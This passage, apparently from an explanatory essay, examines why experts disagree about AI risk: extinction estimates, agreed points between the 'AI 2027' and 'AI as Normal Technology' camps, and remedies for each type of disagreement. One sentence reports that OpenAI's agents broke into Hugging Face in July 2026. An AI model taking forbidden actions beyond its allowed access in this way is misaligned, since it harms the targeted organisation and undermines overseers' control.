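She thinks she will most likely end up slightly further from the sceptics than she is now. She doesn't expect an event that would bring her much closer to them.

These estimates came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Neither eight weeks of discussion nor a single test result is likely to change such broad assumptions.

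The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. Some have occurred since, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so the same 22 people might answer differently today.

Koçak and colleagues cite this project as evidence that experts' disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. It is good evidence of this for disagreements about extinction, but it provides little evidence about disagreements over jobs or relationships. The participants were estimating a probability, and two people who both think extinction would be terrible have few values left to disagree about. What participants wanted done didn't always depend on their estimates. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance.

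### Two camps that agreed about the next few years

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find nothing.

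That November, they set out 11 points of agreement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agree, among other things, that:

- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests of its abilities.
- It may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, such as reliably booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend.
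- Today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems.
- AI companies should have to be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.

The two camps found common ground partly by agreeing to define "strong AGI", a term people use in different ways, as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Both could then agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that nothing would be normal if companies built and deployed it within ten years. The definition turned "Is AI a normal technology?" from what seemed to be a question about what kind of thing AI is into mostly a forecast about when strong AGI will arrive.

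They remain far apart on that forecast. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because AI has to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By November 2026, Claude had done much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician guided its approach. The forecast already looks too cautious, with more than two years to go.

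### Remedies for each type

Koçak and colleagues suggest different remedies for different types of disagreement. The questions in the table are added examples.

| Type | Example of a disagreement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Do surgical robots already operate on their own? | Collect the data and show it to people |
| Forecasts | Will new jobs replace the ones AI takes? | Update as evidence comes in |
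| Causes | Do AI companions keep lonely people from making friends? | Run studies that test the rival explanations |
| Definitions | Does talking to a chatbot count as companionship? | Agree on what the words mean |
| Values | Should the winners compensate the losers? | Explain the position in terms of the other side's values, or negotiate |

The researchers didn't try any of these remedies on anyone, but other studies give some idea of how well they work.

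Research on conspiracy theories offers fairly encouraging evidence that facts can change people's beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory with relevant evidence. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. Facts can probably also correct simple mistakes about AI. Fridman's guests rarely disagreed because of facts, but facts may matter more among the public, where many people believe, for example, that surgical robots already work unaided. Correcting that mistake might make someone less afraid of an operation without changing her mind about AI in general.

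Forecasts can eventually be checked, but both sides may turn out to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* scored predictions from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions about AI and other global risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI's progress.

Writing down predictions before seeing the result keeps people from claiming afterwards that they expected it all along. Researchers on one Princeton-based project wrote down theirs before running a study of AI agents, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the project in May. It tests AI on real-world tasks to update people's expectations.

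Joint research is suited to resolving disagreements about causes, but its record is mixed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars from various such projects said whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. That is useful progress, but these scholars had agreed to work with an opponent, and most people who argue about AI have neither the time nor the wish to do so.

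The joint statement shows that a shared definition can resolve part of a dispute, at least among five or six well-informed people who want to understand each other. It also shows that people can act without agreeing on a forecast. It supports independent audits, which would be useful whether strong AGI comes in 2030 or not for decades. Altman and Dalio could similarly agree on a fund for displaced workers that pays out only if the job losses last, which would cost very little if Altman is right.

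None of these studies tested whether a remedy brings ordinary supporters and opponents of AI closer together. The evidence is thinnest on values, where many of them may disagree most.
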